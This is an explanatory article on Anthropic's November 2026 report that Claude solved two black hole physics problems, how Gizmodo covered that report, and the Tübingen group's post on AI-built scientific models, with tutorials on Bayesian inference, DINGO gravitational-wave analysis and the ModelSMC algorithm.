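# Black hole physics on Anthropic's blog in November 2026, and the Tübingen post on AI-built scientific models

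## What did Anthropic publish about black holes in November 2026, and what did Gizmodo report?

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude family of AI models, runs a research blog where its staff and outside scientists it supports write about AI in science. In a post on 6 November 2026, three researchers in Tübingen, Germany, described how AI can help scientists build models of the things they study. In a post on 17 November, Anthropic reported that Claude had solved two open problems in the theory of black holes. It credits these results to a model it released on 9 November. The technology site Gizmodo ran a very short story about that release with black holes in the headline. The Gizmodo story and the Tübingen post are about different work by different people.

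### Three dates in November

Macke, Gedon and Wahl (2026) wrote *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (hereafter "the Tübingen post") as grantees of AI for Science, Anthropic's programme of support for outside researchers. The post is about how AI is starting to change the way scientists build models, constrain them with data and interpret them. Anthropic filed it under life sciences, among other topics, and its last part is headed "Cells and scales".

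The first trace of the black hole work is dated one day later. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Credits Claude Fable 5.2 for Weak-Coupling Physics Result* (2026), a preprint of 7 November (a paper posted before journal review) reports a calculation about a phase transition in the theory of black holes. A 2003 study had left two possible answers open.

On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two products with the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is available to anyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states near the top that, in prerelease testing, the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch, formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours (rewrote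 it in a language in which a computer can check every step), and "solved two open problems in the physics of black holes". The introduction contains nothing else about black holes. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, mentions new analytical methods for difficult physics computations but not black holes.

The full account followed on 17 November. *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026), the black hole post for short, ties both results to the search for a quantum theory of gravity. One result concerns whether the Hawking-Page transition, an abrupt switch between a hot gas and a black hole, stays abrupt where the usual picture of spacetime fails. The other is a new limit from the modular bootstrap, a method for ruling out candidate theories of a certain kind. Anthropic published this post and the Tübingen post under the same Science team's name and filed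 both under "Discovery", which makes them easier to confuse.

The two problems in the release announcement are almost certainly the two that the black hole post explains, since the number of problems, the model and the subject all match. The evidence is stronger for the phase transition, because EconoTimes reported on 11 November, six days before the black hole post, that Anthropic had credited Fable 5.2 with the result. Nothing as direct ties the modular bootstrap to the announcement. But if the pairs differed, Anthropic would have had a third solved black hole problem from the same model and left it out of a post about such problems, which is hard to believe.

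The preprint identifies the system only as an internal Claude research model and gives no version, as EconoTimes noted, while Anthropic names Fable 5.2. The two descriptions are compatible. Fable 5.2 was still two days from release on 7 November, and Anthropic says the black hole work took place during prerelease testing, so "internal" would have been accurate. The physicists may still have used an earlier variant that differs from the product now on sale. The difference between the names Fable and Mythos matters less, since the underlying model is the same.

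### What Gizmodo's story contains

Dellinger (2026) covered the release for Gizmodo in three sentences, published at 2:32 pm Eastern time on 9 November under the title *Anthropic’s Says Its New AI Model Can Solve Black Hole Mysteries* (the stray "’s" is in the original). A line below them labels the story breaking news, with more details to come. Dellinger links to Anthropic's announcement and reports the company's view that the models are among its most capable, with gains in coding, reasoning and vision. Dellinger also attributes to Anthropic the claim that the models solved "multiple black hole physics problems", designed working electronic devices and formalized a proof.

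Some of Gizmodo's wording is looser than the announcement's. The article refers to "multiple" problems, but there were two. Dellinger described the proof as one for a "longstanding unsolved math problem", but the only proof in Anthropic's list is of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the mathematician Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. Claude put a known proof into a form that a machine can check, which is a large job, and 30 hours is fast.

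Dellinger named neither of the black hole problems and quoted no physicist. The black hole post came out eight days after the story, so Dellinger cannot have drawn on it. The Tübingen post had been online for three days, but the story as it stood on 9 November does not mention it, its authors, their university or their methods. Readers who see Gizmodo's headline and want to know which mysteries Claude solved can find out from the black hole post, not the Tübingen post.

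The headline may also mislead readers about the kind of black holes involved. Claude did calculations in theories that physicists use to find out how gravity and quantum mechanics could fit together. EconoTimes pointed out that the phase-transition result is theoretical physics and has nothing to do with observations of astronomical events. The same is true of the modular bootstrap.

### Models, simulators and probabilities

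The Tübingen post depends on a few ideas from statistics, and a cup of tea is enough to explain them. Suppose the tea starts at 80 °C in a room at 20 °C, and someone takes its temperature now and then. One way to predict the next reading is to draw a smooth curve through the earlier ones. A mechanistic model starts from a process instead. Its parts stand for whatever scientists think produces the data, and here that is heat loss: the tea cools at a rate proportional to how much warmer it is than the room. After $t$ minutes its temperature is then

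$$T(t) = 20 + 60\,e^{-kt},$$

where $k$ is the cooling rate. The smooth curve is of little use if the tea moves to a colder room. The mechanistic model still works there, because the room temperature is one of its parts (the 20 in the formula, which also fixes the 60).

A simulator is a mechanistic model written as a program. The user puts in a value for $k$ and gets back a column of synthetic temperatures, usually with some random error to imitate a real thermometer. Running it in this direction is easy, but scientists mostly need to go the other way, from measured temperatures to $k$. With an imprecise thermometer, several values of $k$ could have produced the same readings.

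The usual remedy is to work with probabilities. The prior is what the scientist believes about $k$ before looking at the data. The likelihood is the probability of the actual data for a given value of $k$. Multiplying the two for every value of $k$, and rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the posterior, the probabilities of the different values once the data are taken into account. In symbols, with $x$ for the data,

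$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid k)\,p(k)}{\sum_{k'} p(x \mid k')\,p(k')}.$$

In a numerical example, the scientist considers only three cooling rates and finds them equally plausible at first. The thermometer has a typical error of 5 degrees, and after ten minutes it reads 63 °C.

| Cooling rate (per minute) | Prior | True temperature at that rate | Likelihood of reading 63 °C (relative) | Posterior |
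|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 33% | 69.1 °C | 0.47 | 32% |
| 0.04 | 33% | 60.2 °C | 0.86 | 59% |
| 0.06 | 33% | 52.9 °C | 0.13 | 9% |

The middle rate is now the most probable, but the slowest is barely less probable than before. We can't learn more than that from one bad reading. The posterior is useful because it shows how much doubt is left, which a single best estimate would hide. A scientist could use the same arithmetic to compare whole models, such as the one above and one in which the tea also loses heat by evaporation, and get a probability for each.

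For tea, the likelihood is a short formula, but for many simulators nobody can write it down. A simulated nerve cell, for example, may have thousands of channels that open and close at random, and the probability of a particular voltage recording would be a sum over every sequence of openings and closings that could have produced it. Simulation-based inference methods avoid calculating the likelihood by running the simulator many times and estimating the posterior from the runs.

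### Black holes as hot objects

A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that nothing inside can get out, not even light. The boundary of that region is called the horizon, and it has no material surface. According to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, someone who fell through the horizon of a very large black hole would notice nothing special at that moment, but could no longer return or send a signal out. The horizon of a black hole that does not rotate has a radius of $2GM/c^2$, where $M$ is the mass, $G$ the gravitational constant and $c$ the speed of light. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, the radius is about three kilometres.

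In general relativity on its own, a black hole only absorbs. In 1974 Stephen Hawking added quantum mechanics to the calculation and found that a black hole also gives off heat, as if it were a warm body with the temperature

$$T = \frac{\hbar c^3}{8\pi G M k_B},$$

where $\hbar$ is Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects, and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. This is the Hawking temperature. Thompson (2026), in *The Shape of a Black Hole*, takes care to separate it from the temperature of the superheated gas that swirls around many black holes: the heat here comes from the black hole itself, that is, from empty, distorted spacetime. The amounts are tiny. A black hole with the Sun's mass has a temperature of about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero, far below the 2.7 degrees of the faint radiation that fills the universe, so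 at present it would take in more heat than it gives off.

Something with a temperature should also have an entropy, which measures in how many ways the microscopic parts of a thing can be arranged without any visible difference. (Strictly, it is the logarithm of that number, times $k_B$.) For a black hole Jacob Bekenstein and Hawking arrived at

$$S = \frac{k_B c^3 A}{4 G \hbar},$$

with $A$ the area of the horizon. For the Sun's mass this is about $10^{77}$ in units of $k_B$, against roughly $10^{58}$ for the Sun as it is now, a ball of hot gas. Two things about the formula have kept theorists busy ever since. Entropy normally grows with the volume of a thing, and here it grows with the area. And it is unclear what the formula counts. In a gas, entropy counts arrangements of atoms, but in general relativity a black hole has a mass, a spin and an electric charge and no further detail at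 all. If $10^{77}$ is right, some enormous number of hidden states must exist that general relativity leaves out.

Because $M$ is in the denominator of the temperature formula, a black hole that loses energy becomes hotter, radiates faster and loses still more. An ordinary object cools as it loses heat until it is in balance with its surroundings, but a black hole in ordinary empty space cannot reach that balance. Thompson writes that black holes can nevertheless undergo phase transitions, as water does when it turns to steam. For the Hawking-Page transition, physicists first have to put the black hole into a space where it can be stable.

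### Quantum gravity, and gravity in a box

A theory of quantum gravity would unite general relativity with quantum mechanics and explain, among other things, what the entropy formula counts. Nobody has found one. The obvious approach is to take general relativity and apply the standard recipe for turning a classical theory into a quantum one. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, explains why this goes wrong early on. The recipe replaces ordinary quantities with operators, whose order of multiplication matters. General relativity doesn't determine the order, and different choices lead to different theories. The resulting quantum theory also isn't guaranteed to reduce to general relativity at everyday scales.

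On 25 November a Stanford physicist posted a paper that is also easy to confuse with Anthropic's black hole post. It claims a quantum theory of gravity and credits GPT-6 Astra, a model from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, in its acknowledgements. The physicist Oppenheim judged that the paper "doesn't even come close". Anthropic's result was much narrower. It reported answers to two definite questions that came up in the search for quantum gravity, and neither answer depends on having the full theory, which physicists still lack.

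Much of that search takes place in anti-de Sitter space, or AdS, which physicists like because they can do calculations there. AdS is a spacetime with the same negative curvature everywhere, like that of a saddle. Light sent outwards reaches the edge and comes back in a finite time, provided the edge reflects it, as physicists normally assume. The space therefore traps heat like a box with mirrored walls. A small black hole in the box still evaporates, but a large one, with a horizon wide compared with the scale on which the space curves, can stay in balance with its own radiation indefinitely. This is because it gets hotter when it gains energy, as ordinary matter does. Hawking and Don Page found in 1983 that the box contains only hot gas below a certain temperature, and that a black hole forms above it. Astronomers will not see this transition, because the expansion of the real universe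 is speeding up, which does not happen in AdS.

They can calculate so much there because of a link to theories without gravity. A conformal field theory, or CFT, is a quantum theory that looks the same at every length scale. A magnet comes close to this at the temperature where it loses its magnetism. Patches of aligned atoms then occur in all sizes, and a blurred picture from far away has the same statistics as a close-up. In 1997 Juan Maldacena proposed that certain theories of gravity in AdS are equivalent to CFTs on the boundary of that space, which has one dimension fewer. This equivalence is called the holographic duality, after holograms, which store a three-dimensional image on a flat film. Every quantity on one side has a counterpart on the other. A black hole in AdS corresponds to a hot state of the CFT with the same temperature and entropy, and on the CFT side the entropy counts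 the states of an ordinary quantum theory. The duality also roughly explains why Bekenstein and Hawking's formula uses the black hole's area, since these states belong to a system with one dimension fewer.

Physicists have no general proof of the duality, but it has passed many tests, and they use it in both directions. For instance, *Frame-dependency of the confinement temperature in a strongly-coupled plasma under rotation* (2026) studies a spinning black hole in AdS to work out the temperature at which a spinning plasma goes through a phase change called deconfinement. In theories like the one for quarks and gluons, the particles stay bound in neutral combinations at low temperature and separate at high temperature. *Thermal Giant Graviton Expansion* (2026) states that when the particles interact strongly, their deconfinement is the Hawking-Page transition as seen from the boundary.

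When the particles in the CFT interact strongly, the corresponding spacetime is smooth and gently curved, and general relativity works well. As the interactions weaken, the CFT becomes easier to handle, but the curvature grows until the idea of a smooth spacetime is no longer useful. Physicists can then study black holes only through the CFT. The preprint of 7 November is about this weakly interacting case.

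### The partition function

Both results in the black hole post concern partition functions, so this last concept needs a little more detail. The partition function of a system is a sum over all its possible states, in which each state counts for less the more energy it has:

$$Z = \sum_i e^{-E_i/k_B T}.$$

In a system with only two states, one with energy zero and one with energy $E$, the first contributes 1 to the sum $Z$ and the second contributes $e^{-E/k_B T}$. The probability of finding the system in either state is that state's share of the total. The upper state has a probability of about 0.005% when $k_B T$ is a tenth of $E$, and about 47.5% when $k_B T$ is ten times $E$. The same principle applies to real systems, which have vastly more states. Anyone who knows $Z$ at every temperature can derive the average energy, the entropy and the temperatures at which the system changes phase.

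Gravity also has a partition function, at least in approximation, although nobody can list its states. Physicists instead sum over possible shapes of spacetime, weighting each shape $g$ by $e^{-I[g]}$, where $I$ is the action, a number that general relativity assigns to the shape. *Frame-dependency of the confinement temperature in a strongly-coupled plasma under rotation* uses the standard shortcut of keeping only the shape with the smallest action, which has the largest weight. The two candidates are AdS containing only heat, which has the smaller action at low temperature, and AdS containing a black hole, which has the smaller action at high temperature. The Hawking-Page transition happens at the temperature where the two actions are equal.

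In a conformal field theory with one dimension of space and one of time, the partition function has a symmetry that makes it unusually restrictive. Let space be a circle. In calculations at a fixed temperature, time also becomes a circle, with a circumference $\beta$ that is inversely proportional to the temperature, and the two circles together form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Nothing in the theory depends on which circle one calls space and which one time. If the space circle has length $2\pi$, swapping them gives

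$$Z(\beta) = Z\!\left(\frac{4\pi^2}{\beta}\right),$$

so the behaviour at high temperature fixes the behaviour at low temperature and the other way round. Most lists of energies that one might write down break this rule, and a theory with such a list cannot exist. The modular bootstrap exploits the rule to find out which lists are possible. *The Spectral Edge at Large Central Charge and Black Hole Statistics* (2026) gives the programme's flagship question: how far above the lowest state can the next one lie, leaving aside those that follow from the lowest by symmetry alone? Through the holographic duality this becomes a question about gravity in three-dimensional AdS, where black holes are among the states that can fill the gap.

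## Does the Tübingen post contain a black hole example?

The title, summary and section headings of the Tübingen post don't mention black holes or gravitational waves, the ripples in spacetime that colliding black holes send out. The only concrete subject they mention is cells. The running text could still contain a black hole example. If it does, the example most likely comes from DINGO, a program for analysing gravitational waves that Jakob Macke, one of the post's authors, helped to develop. DINGO is unrelated to the two problems that Anthropic says Claude solved.

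Macke and colleagues open their post with "A three-step program". The headings that follow cover how to constrain models ("Splitting the bill"), build them ("The bill, one level up") and interpret them ("Lost in translation"). The bill is presumably a restaurant bill, where the total alone doesn't determine what each guest ate. Constraining a model means using data to narrow down its parameters, which DINGO does for black holes. The group's ModelSMC algorithm builds models by having a language model propose simulators.

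According to Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026), the grant behind the post consists of free Claude credits, and the programme started in May 2025. Macke heads the Machine Learning in Science group at the University of Tübingen, and the first DINGO paper already lists that affiliation.

That paper is *Real-time gravitational-wave science with neural posterior estimation* (2021), which Macke wrote with Maximilian Dax, Stephen Green, Jonathan Gair, Alessandra Buonanno and Bernhard Schölkopf. DINGO, short for Deep Inference for Gravitational-wave Observations, is a neural network that physicists train only to infer the probable masses, spins and distances of black holes from detector data. It is not Claude or any other language model, and it can't read a question or do a derivation. The paper appeared almost two years before Anthropic released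 the first Claude. DINGO also deals with black holes that astronomers have detected, not theoretical ones in anti-de Sitter space.

### What the detectors record

Two black holes orbiting each other lose energy to gravitational waves. As the orbit shrinks, they circle faster, and the waves become stronger and higher in frequency until the two merge. The new black hole vibrates briefly and then settles down. The signal is a rising chirp when played as sound. For black holes of about thirty solar masses, current detectors can pick up roughly a second of it.

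By the time the waves reach Earth, they change distances very slightly. Each of the two LIGO detectors in the United States sends laser light down two four-kilometre arms at right angles. A passing wave stretches one arm while it squeezes the other, so the returning light gets out of step. Thousands of times a second, the detector records the strain, which is the difference between the arm lengths divided by the length of an arm. A strong signal reaches a strain of about $10^{-21}$, or a difference of $4 \times 10^{-18}$ metres, about a four-hundredth of the width of a proton. Ground tremors, warm mirrors and the graininess of the laser light also add to the recorded strain. The European detector Virgo, near Pisa, works the same way, and small differences in arrival time between the sites show roughly where in the sky the signal came from.

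To interpret such a recording, physicists need a simulator, which here means a program that calculates the waveform a detector would receive from two black holes with given properties. Solving Einstein's equations in full for one merger can take a supercomputer weeks, so physicists usually use approximate simulators that they have checked against full solutions. These produce a waveform in a fraction of a second.

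The simulator needs 15 numbers for two black holes on a nearly circular orbit. Two are the masses, and each spin takes three because it has a direction as well as a size. The other seven are the distance, two sky coordinates, the tilt of the orbit towards Earth, its orientation in the plane of the sky, the black holes' position on their orbit at a reference moment (the phase), and the time of the merger.

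*Fast and accurate parameter estimation of high-redshift sources with the Einstein Telescope* (2025), which applies DINGO to a planned European detector, uses the standard description of the data,

$$d = h(\theta) + n,$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $h(\theta)$ for the simulated waveform and $n$ for random noise. The task is the same as with the cup of tea, only with 15 unknowns, and so is the formula for the posterior, known as Bayes' rule: $p(\theta \mid d) = p(d \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)/p(d)$. The denominator $p(d)$, which statisticians call the evidence, is the probability of the data under the model as a whole, averaged over every parameter value that the prior allows.

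Unlike the simulated nerve cell, this simulator has a likelihood that physicists can write down. If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and its typical strength $\sigma_j$ at each frequency $j$ is stable, then

$$p(d \mid \theta) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \frac{|d_j - h_j(\theta)|^2}{\sigma_j^2}\right).$$

To compute the likelihood, one subtracts the simulated waveform from the data and checks whether the remainder looks like ordinary noise. Trying every combination of parameters is impractical, since even ten values for each would give $10^{15}$ combinations. Standard codes avoid this with samplers, which move through the parameter space step by step and spend most of their time in the probable regions. They still have to simulate a waveform at every step, often millions of times, and then start again for the next merger. Simulation-based inference is attractive here mainly for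 its speed, because the likelihood is known but slow to explore.

### Different black holes, nearly the same chirp

Quite different pairs of black holes can produce almost the same signal. While the two are still well apart, the masses affect the rise in frequency almost entirely through one combination, the chirp mass:

$$\mathcal{M} = \frac{(m_1 m_2)^{3/5}}{(m_1 + m_2)^{1/5}}.$$

In the simplest approximation, the frequency $f$ of the waves grows at the rate

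$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{96}{5}\,\pi^{8/3}\left(\frac{G\mathcal{M}}{c^3}\right)^{5/3} f^{11/3}.$$

The individual masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ appear in this equation only inside $\mathcal{M}$. A physicist who measures how fast the pitch rises can solve for the chirp mass, but many pairs of masses give the same chirp mass.

| Masses (in Suns) | Product | Sum | Chirp mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 and 29 | 1,044 | 65.0 | 28.1 |
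| 45 and 23.7 | 1,066.5 | 68.7 | 28.1 |
| 32.3 and 32.3 | 1,043.3 | 64.6 | 28.1 |
| 45 and 29 | 1,305 | 74.0 | 31.3 |

The first pair has the masses that physicists originally published for the first merger ever detected, in September 2015. In the second, one black hole is nearly twice as heavy as the other, and in the third they are equal, yet at this level of approximation all three pairs chirp alike. The last pair does not. Its frequency rises about 20% faster at any given pitch, so a clear recording would rule it out. (The expansion of the universe stretches the waves on their way here and makes all masses look somewhat larger, by about 9% for the 2015 merger. Physicists correct for this with the distance.)

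The posterior for the two masses is therefore a long, thin band of pairs with nearly the same chirp mass. The signal from the last few orbits shortens this band, because by then the mass ratio and the spins also affect the waveform. But the effect of spin can partly resemble that of a different mass ratio, and noise may hide these details in a faint signal.

A change in tilt can also look like a change in distance. Gravitational waves are strongest along the axis of the orbit, so a binary seen face-on appears louder than a tilted one at the same distance. A face-on binary a billion light years away therefore produces nearly the same signal as an otherwise identical one tilted by 30 degrees and 870 million light years away. Each of the two wave components that a detector can respond to differs in strength by less than 1%, and no present detector could tell the binaries apart. An analysis has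 to include both possibilities, with their probabilities. DINGO's output is a large set of possible answers (samples) in which the more probable ones occur more often.

### Training on mergers that never happened

DINGO uses neural posterior estimation, which trains a network to infer parameters from data using many simulated examples whose true parameters are known. To make each example, the programmer draws a set of parameters from the prior, simulates the waveform and adds noise. The Einstein Telescope study used 5 million waveforms. The program generated fresh noise throughout training, so the network could not simply memorise recordings.

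For each example, the network has to assign probabilities to all possible parameter values. The training program then looks up the probability that it gave to the true ones. Over $N$ examples, the penalty is

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log q(\theta_i \mid d_i),$$

where $q$ is the network's approximation of the posterior. Training consists of many small adjustments to the network, each of which lowers this penalty a little.

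The tea example shows why a network can learn the posterior without ever being shown one. Suppose someone simulates a million cups, with the three cooling rates equally common, and picks out those in which the thermometer reads 63 °C after ten minutes. About 32% of these will have the slowest rate, 59% the middle one and 9% the fastest, matching the posterior that Bayes' rule gave earlier. A network that assigns exactly these probabilities has an average penalty of 0.89 on these cups. An overconfident network, with 90% on the middle rate and 5% on each of the others, is right about the most probable rate but has an average penalty of 1.29, because it gets a large penalty on the 41% of cups that cooled at another rate. No other set of probabilities has a lower average penalty than 32%, 59% and 9%, so the network can lower its penalty only by moving towards the posterior.

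*Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) describes training as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior to the network's density, averaged over the data. This divergence measures how badly one distribution approximates another. Its average equals the loss minus a constant that does not depend on the network, so lowering the loss also lowers the average divergence.

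With 15 continuous parameters the network can't list probabilities in a table. DINGO has two parts to deal with this. The first is an embedding network, which compresses the strain data to a set of 128 numbers in the Einstein Telescope study. The second is a normalizing flow. It starts from a plain bell-shaped cloud of points and stretches, squeezes and bends the cloud into the shape of the posterior, and the 128 numbers determine how. Each of these deformations is reversible, so the program can always work out the density at a given point: where the flow stretches the cloud to twice its width, the density falls by half. In symbols,

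$$q(\theta \mid d) = p_0\big(f_d^{-1}(\theta)\big)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f_d^{-1}(\theta)}{\partial \theta}\right|,$$

where $p_0$ is the density of the original cloud and $f_d$ is the deformation for the data $d$. The determinant keeps account of the stretching. Flows are not the only option. Arruda, Bracher and colleagues, in *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference*, review the use of diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators, for the same purpose.

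Training the network takes far longer than analyzing one merger, but the physicists have to do it only once. The trained network then produces samples for each new event in seconds, without calculating any likelihoods, as *Accelerated inference of microlensed gravitational waves with machine learning* (2025) explains. Statisticians call this amortized inference, by analogy with spreading the cost of a large purchase over many years of use.

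Macke and colleagues also published a technique, group equivariant neural posterior estimation, that reduces how much the network has to learn. If a signal arrives two milliseconds later, the data shift by two milliseconds, but nothing else about the black holes changes. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples, separately for every detector. In their technique, a second network estimates the arrival time at each detector, and the program uses these estimates to line up the recordings. The main network then only receives signals aligned to nearly the same time.

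A harder problem is that the detectors' noise changes over the months as engineers adjust them, so a network trained on last year's noise may misread this year's signals. Macke and others addressed this problem in *Adapting to noise distribution shifts in flow-based gravitational-wave inference* (2022).

### The first test, and a correction

The 2021 paper tested DINGO on eight real events from LIGO and Virgo's first catalogue. DINGO took 20 seconds per event, compared with about a day for standard codes, and its posteriors agreed very closely with theirs. The comparison is a good test of the network because the standard codes calculate the likelihood directly and don't share any faults the network may have. It can't show that the waveforms are right, though, because both methods will have the same error if the simulator leaves out something that happens in real mergers.

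Eight good results also don't guarantee that the ninth will be good. The Einstein Telescope study gives two reasons why DINGO's samples may deviate from the true posterior: the network may not have trained for long enough, or it may not be flexible enough to match the posterior's shape. Running a standard code every time would reveal such errors, but it would also take the day that DINGO had saved.

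Importance sampling solves most of this problem. It treats the network's samples as proposals, and gives each one a weight,

$$w_i = \frac{p(d \mid \theta_i)\,p(\theta_i)}{q(\theta_i \mid d)}.$$

The numerator is the likelihood times the prior, which physicists can calculate exactly for any single set of parameters. The denominator is the density the network gave to the same parameters. The weight is therefore large for samples the network produced too rarely and small for those it produced too often.

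The tea shows how well this can work. Say that a badly trained network assigns 20%, 60% and 20% to the three cooling rates instead of 32%, 59% and 9%. Out of 1,000 samples, 200 have the slowest rate, 600 the middle one and 200 the fastest. The priors are equal and can be left out. Dividing the relative likelihoods from the earlier table by the network's probabilities gives these weights:

| Cooling rate (per minute) | Samples | Weight of each | Total weight | Share of total |
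|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 200 | 0.47 / 0.20 = 2.35 | 470 | 32% |
| 0.04 | 600 | 0.86 / 0.60 = 1.43 | 860 | 59% |
| 0.06 | 200 | 0.13 / 0.20 = 0.65 | 130 | 9% |

The weighted samples have the correct posterior, although the network was wrong. Weighting loses some precision, since a few heavily weighted samples carry less information than many equally weighted ones. A standard formula, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, gives about 880, so the 1,000 flawed samples carry as much information as about 880 perfect ones. The ratio, here 88%, is the sample efficiency. If it is very low, the network has probably misjudged the event, and the physicists know to use another method. The average weight, with the prior included, is an estimate of the evidence $p(d)$.

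Importance sampling can correct proportions only among answers that the network proposes at least occasionally. If the network had given the slowest rate a probability of zero, there would be no samples at that rate to reweight, and the correction could not recover the true 32%. The Einstein Telescope study points out that the evidence would then also be biased.

Dax, Macke and colleagues published this version, DINGO-IS, in 2023 and ran it on 42 black hole mergers. The median efficiency was about 10%. That is much lower than for the tea, but 15 parameters leave far more room for error than one, and standard samplers are about a hundred times less efficient. *Accelerated inference of microlensed gravitational waves with machine learning* notes that, with a reasonable efficiency, the corrected method needs many fewer likelihood calculations than a conventional sampler. These calculations can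 also run in parallel, because no sample depends on the one before.

### DINGO in 2025 and 2026

More recently, researchers have used the time DINGO saves to study more than the masses and spins, including whether something massive lay between the black holes and Earth. Its gravity would act as a lens and distort the waves. *Identification and characterization of distorted gravitational waves by lensing using deep learning* (2025) presents a version called DINGO-lensing and compares it with bilby, a standard code, on a simulated signal. The posteriors matched for the chirp mass, mass ratio, spins, distance and tilt, and both contained the values used in the simulation. DINGO-lensing took about 40 seconds.

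To decide whether a signal is lensed, the study divides the evidence for the lensed model by the evidence for the unlensed one. This ratio, the Bayes factor, is how many times more probable the data are with a lens than without. Bilby gave $10^{19.0}$ and DINGO-lensing gave $10^{18.9}$. These differ by about a quarter, which doesn't matter when both favor a lens so strongly. But this was an easy case. A faint lens with a Bayes factor near 1 would be a harder test, and so would a real signal, whose noise doesn't always match the simulator's assumptions.

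*Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation*, from November 2026, does use observed events, to test whether mergers follow general relativity. It raises the number of parameters to 21, presumably the usual 15 plus six for possible departures from the theory. Such tests are slow with conventional samplers, and the extra parameters make the old ambiguity worse, because a small departure might look like a slightly different mass or spin. Varying all the parameters at once shows how much of an apparent departure the ordinary ones could explain.

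The network in this study proposes values for 20 of the 21 parameters. A separate step then draws the phase for each sample, and importance sampling corrects the full set. The proposals come quickly, but the total time also includes the phase step and the likelihood calculations for the weights. The study compared the network with bilby-tgr, a version of the standard code for tests of relativity. To make the comparison fair, both programs used a prior in which mergers are spread evenly through space, within the same distance limits.

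Astronomers also use neural posterior estimation for neutron stars, the dense remnants of stars that were not heavy enough to become black holes. NICER, an X-ray telescope on the International Space Station, records how a neutron star brightens and dims as hot spots on its surface turn in and out of view. The star's gravity bends the light, so the shape of the pulses depends on its mass and radius. Guillot (2026), in *Simulation-based inference for neutron star pulse profile modeling*, used a variant that trains in rounds and concentrates on parameter values that still look plausible given the data. It was between 32.7 and 241.8 times faster than MultiNest, a widely used sampler, and gave consistent posteriors. Their evidence estimates agreed to within a factor of about 1.5. Guillot used synthetic data and simple stars with one or two circular spots, and expects the gain in speed to make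 more complex models feasible.

In all of these studies, people wrote the simulator, and the network only identified which parameter values fit. If no values of the 15 or 21 parameters reproduce a signal, DINGO can't produce a different kind of model.

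## How does the Tübingen group have AI build a scientific model?

The second step in Macke and colleagues' post is building models, and their method for it is ModelSMC. It searches among whole simulators, whereas DINGO searches only among parameter values. A language model writes candidate programs, and ModelSMC weights each one according to how probable it makes the data. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method. Three of the paper's five authors later wrote the Tübingen post, and the other two work at the pharmaceutical company Boehringer Ingelheim. Wahl and colleagues posted the paper on 20 February 2026 and published it at ICML, a large machine learning conference.

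The paper uses two real datasets, blood measurements from healthy people on controlled diets and voltage recordings from mouse brain cells, and no astrophysical data. Its closest link to black holes is its opening sentence, which mentions gravitational waves as a discovery that relied on formal models.

### A posterior over programs

For the cup of tea, Bayes' rule gave probabilities to three cooling rates within one model. ModelSMC applies the same rule to whole simulators:

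$$p(m \mid x) \propto p(x \mid m)\,p(m), \qquad p(x \mid m) = \int p(x \mid m, \theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

Here $m$ is a program, $x$ is the observed data and $\theta$ represents the program's parameters. The integral is the evidence, an average over parameter values, as in the gravitational-wave analyses.

Averaging penalizes models that fit well only at a few parameter settings. The relative likelihoods of the three cooling rates in the simple tea model average 0.49. A more elaborate model might match the reading perfectly (a relative likelihood of 1) at one of ten equally plausible settings but fit very badly at the other nine, so its average would be about 0.10. If the two models were equally plausible at the start, the simple one is now about five times as probable, even though its best fit is worse.

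Scientists choose the prior for the parameters, usually as a plausible range for each. The prior for the programs, $p(m)$, is the distribution of programs the language model would produce for the task without any information from the data, and nobody writes it down. A mechanism common in textbooks presumably has a high prior, and an unpublished one may have a prior near zero. Strictly speaking, changing the language model changes the prior and therefore the posterior.

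### One round of the algorithm

The SMC in ModelSMC stands for sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods that engineers use to track moving objects, for example by radar. The tracking program keeps many weighted guesses, called particles, about where the object is. It copies the good guesses, drops the bad ones, moves the copies a little and weights them again. In ModelSMC the particles are simulators, and the language model moves one by rewriting its code. Ordinary applications use between a hundred and a hundred thousand particles. Wahl and colleagues used 50 in their main experiments because each new particle takes a call to a language model and up to thousands of simulations.

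A round starts with a check on whether a few candidates hold most of the weight. The measure is the effective sample size,

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is the formula from DINGO's importance sampling for weights that add up to one. Take four candidates with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The squares are 0.49 and three times 0.01, which makes 0.52, so the population is worth about 1.9 effective candidates out of four. Four equal weights would give 4.

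If the effective sample size is below a set threshold, the program resamples by filling the four places with copies of the old candidates, in proportion to their weights. The leader should get 2.8 places on average. ModelSMC's resampling method stays as close to such averages as whole numbers allow, so the leader gets three places 80% of the time and two otherwise. If the effective sample size is high enough, the population stays as it is.

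Next, the program keeps each candidate unchanged with 80% probability and otherwise has the language model write a new version. The prompt contains the code of up to three of the candidate's ancestors, written feedback on how they did, and a fixed description of the task. In the neuroscience experiment, it also includes an instruction to make only one or two targeted changes at a time. With 50 candidates, the language model writes about ten new programs per round, or about 150 over the 15 rounds of a full run.

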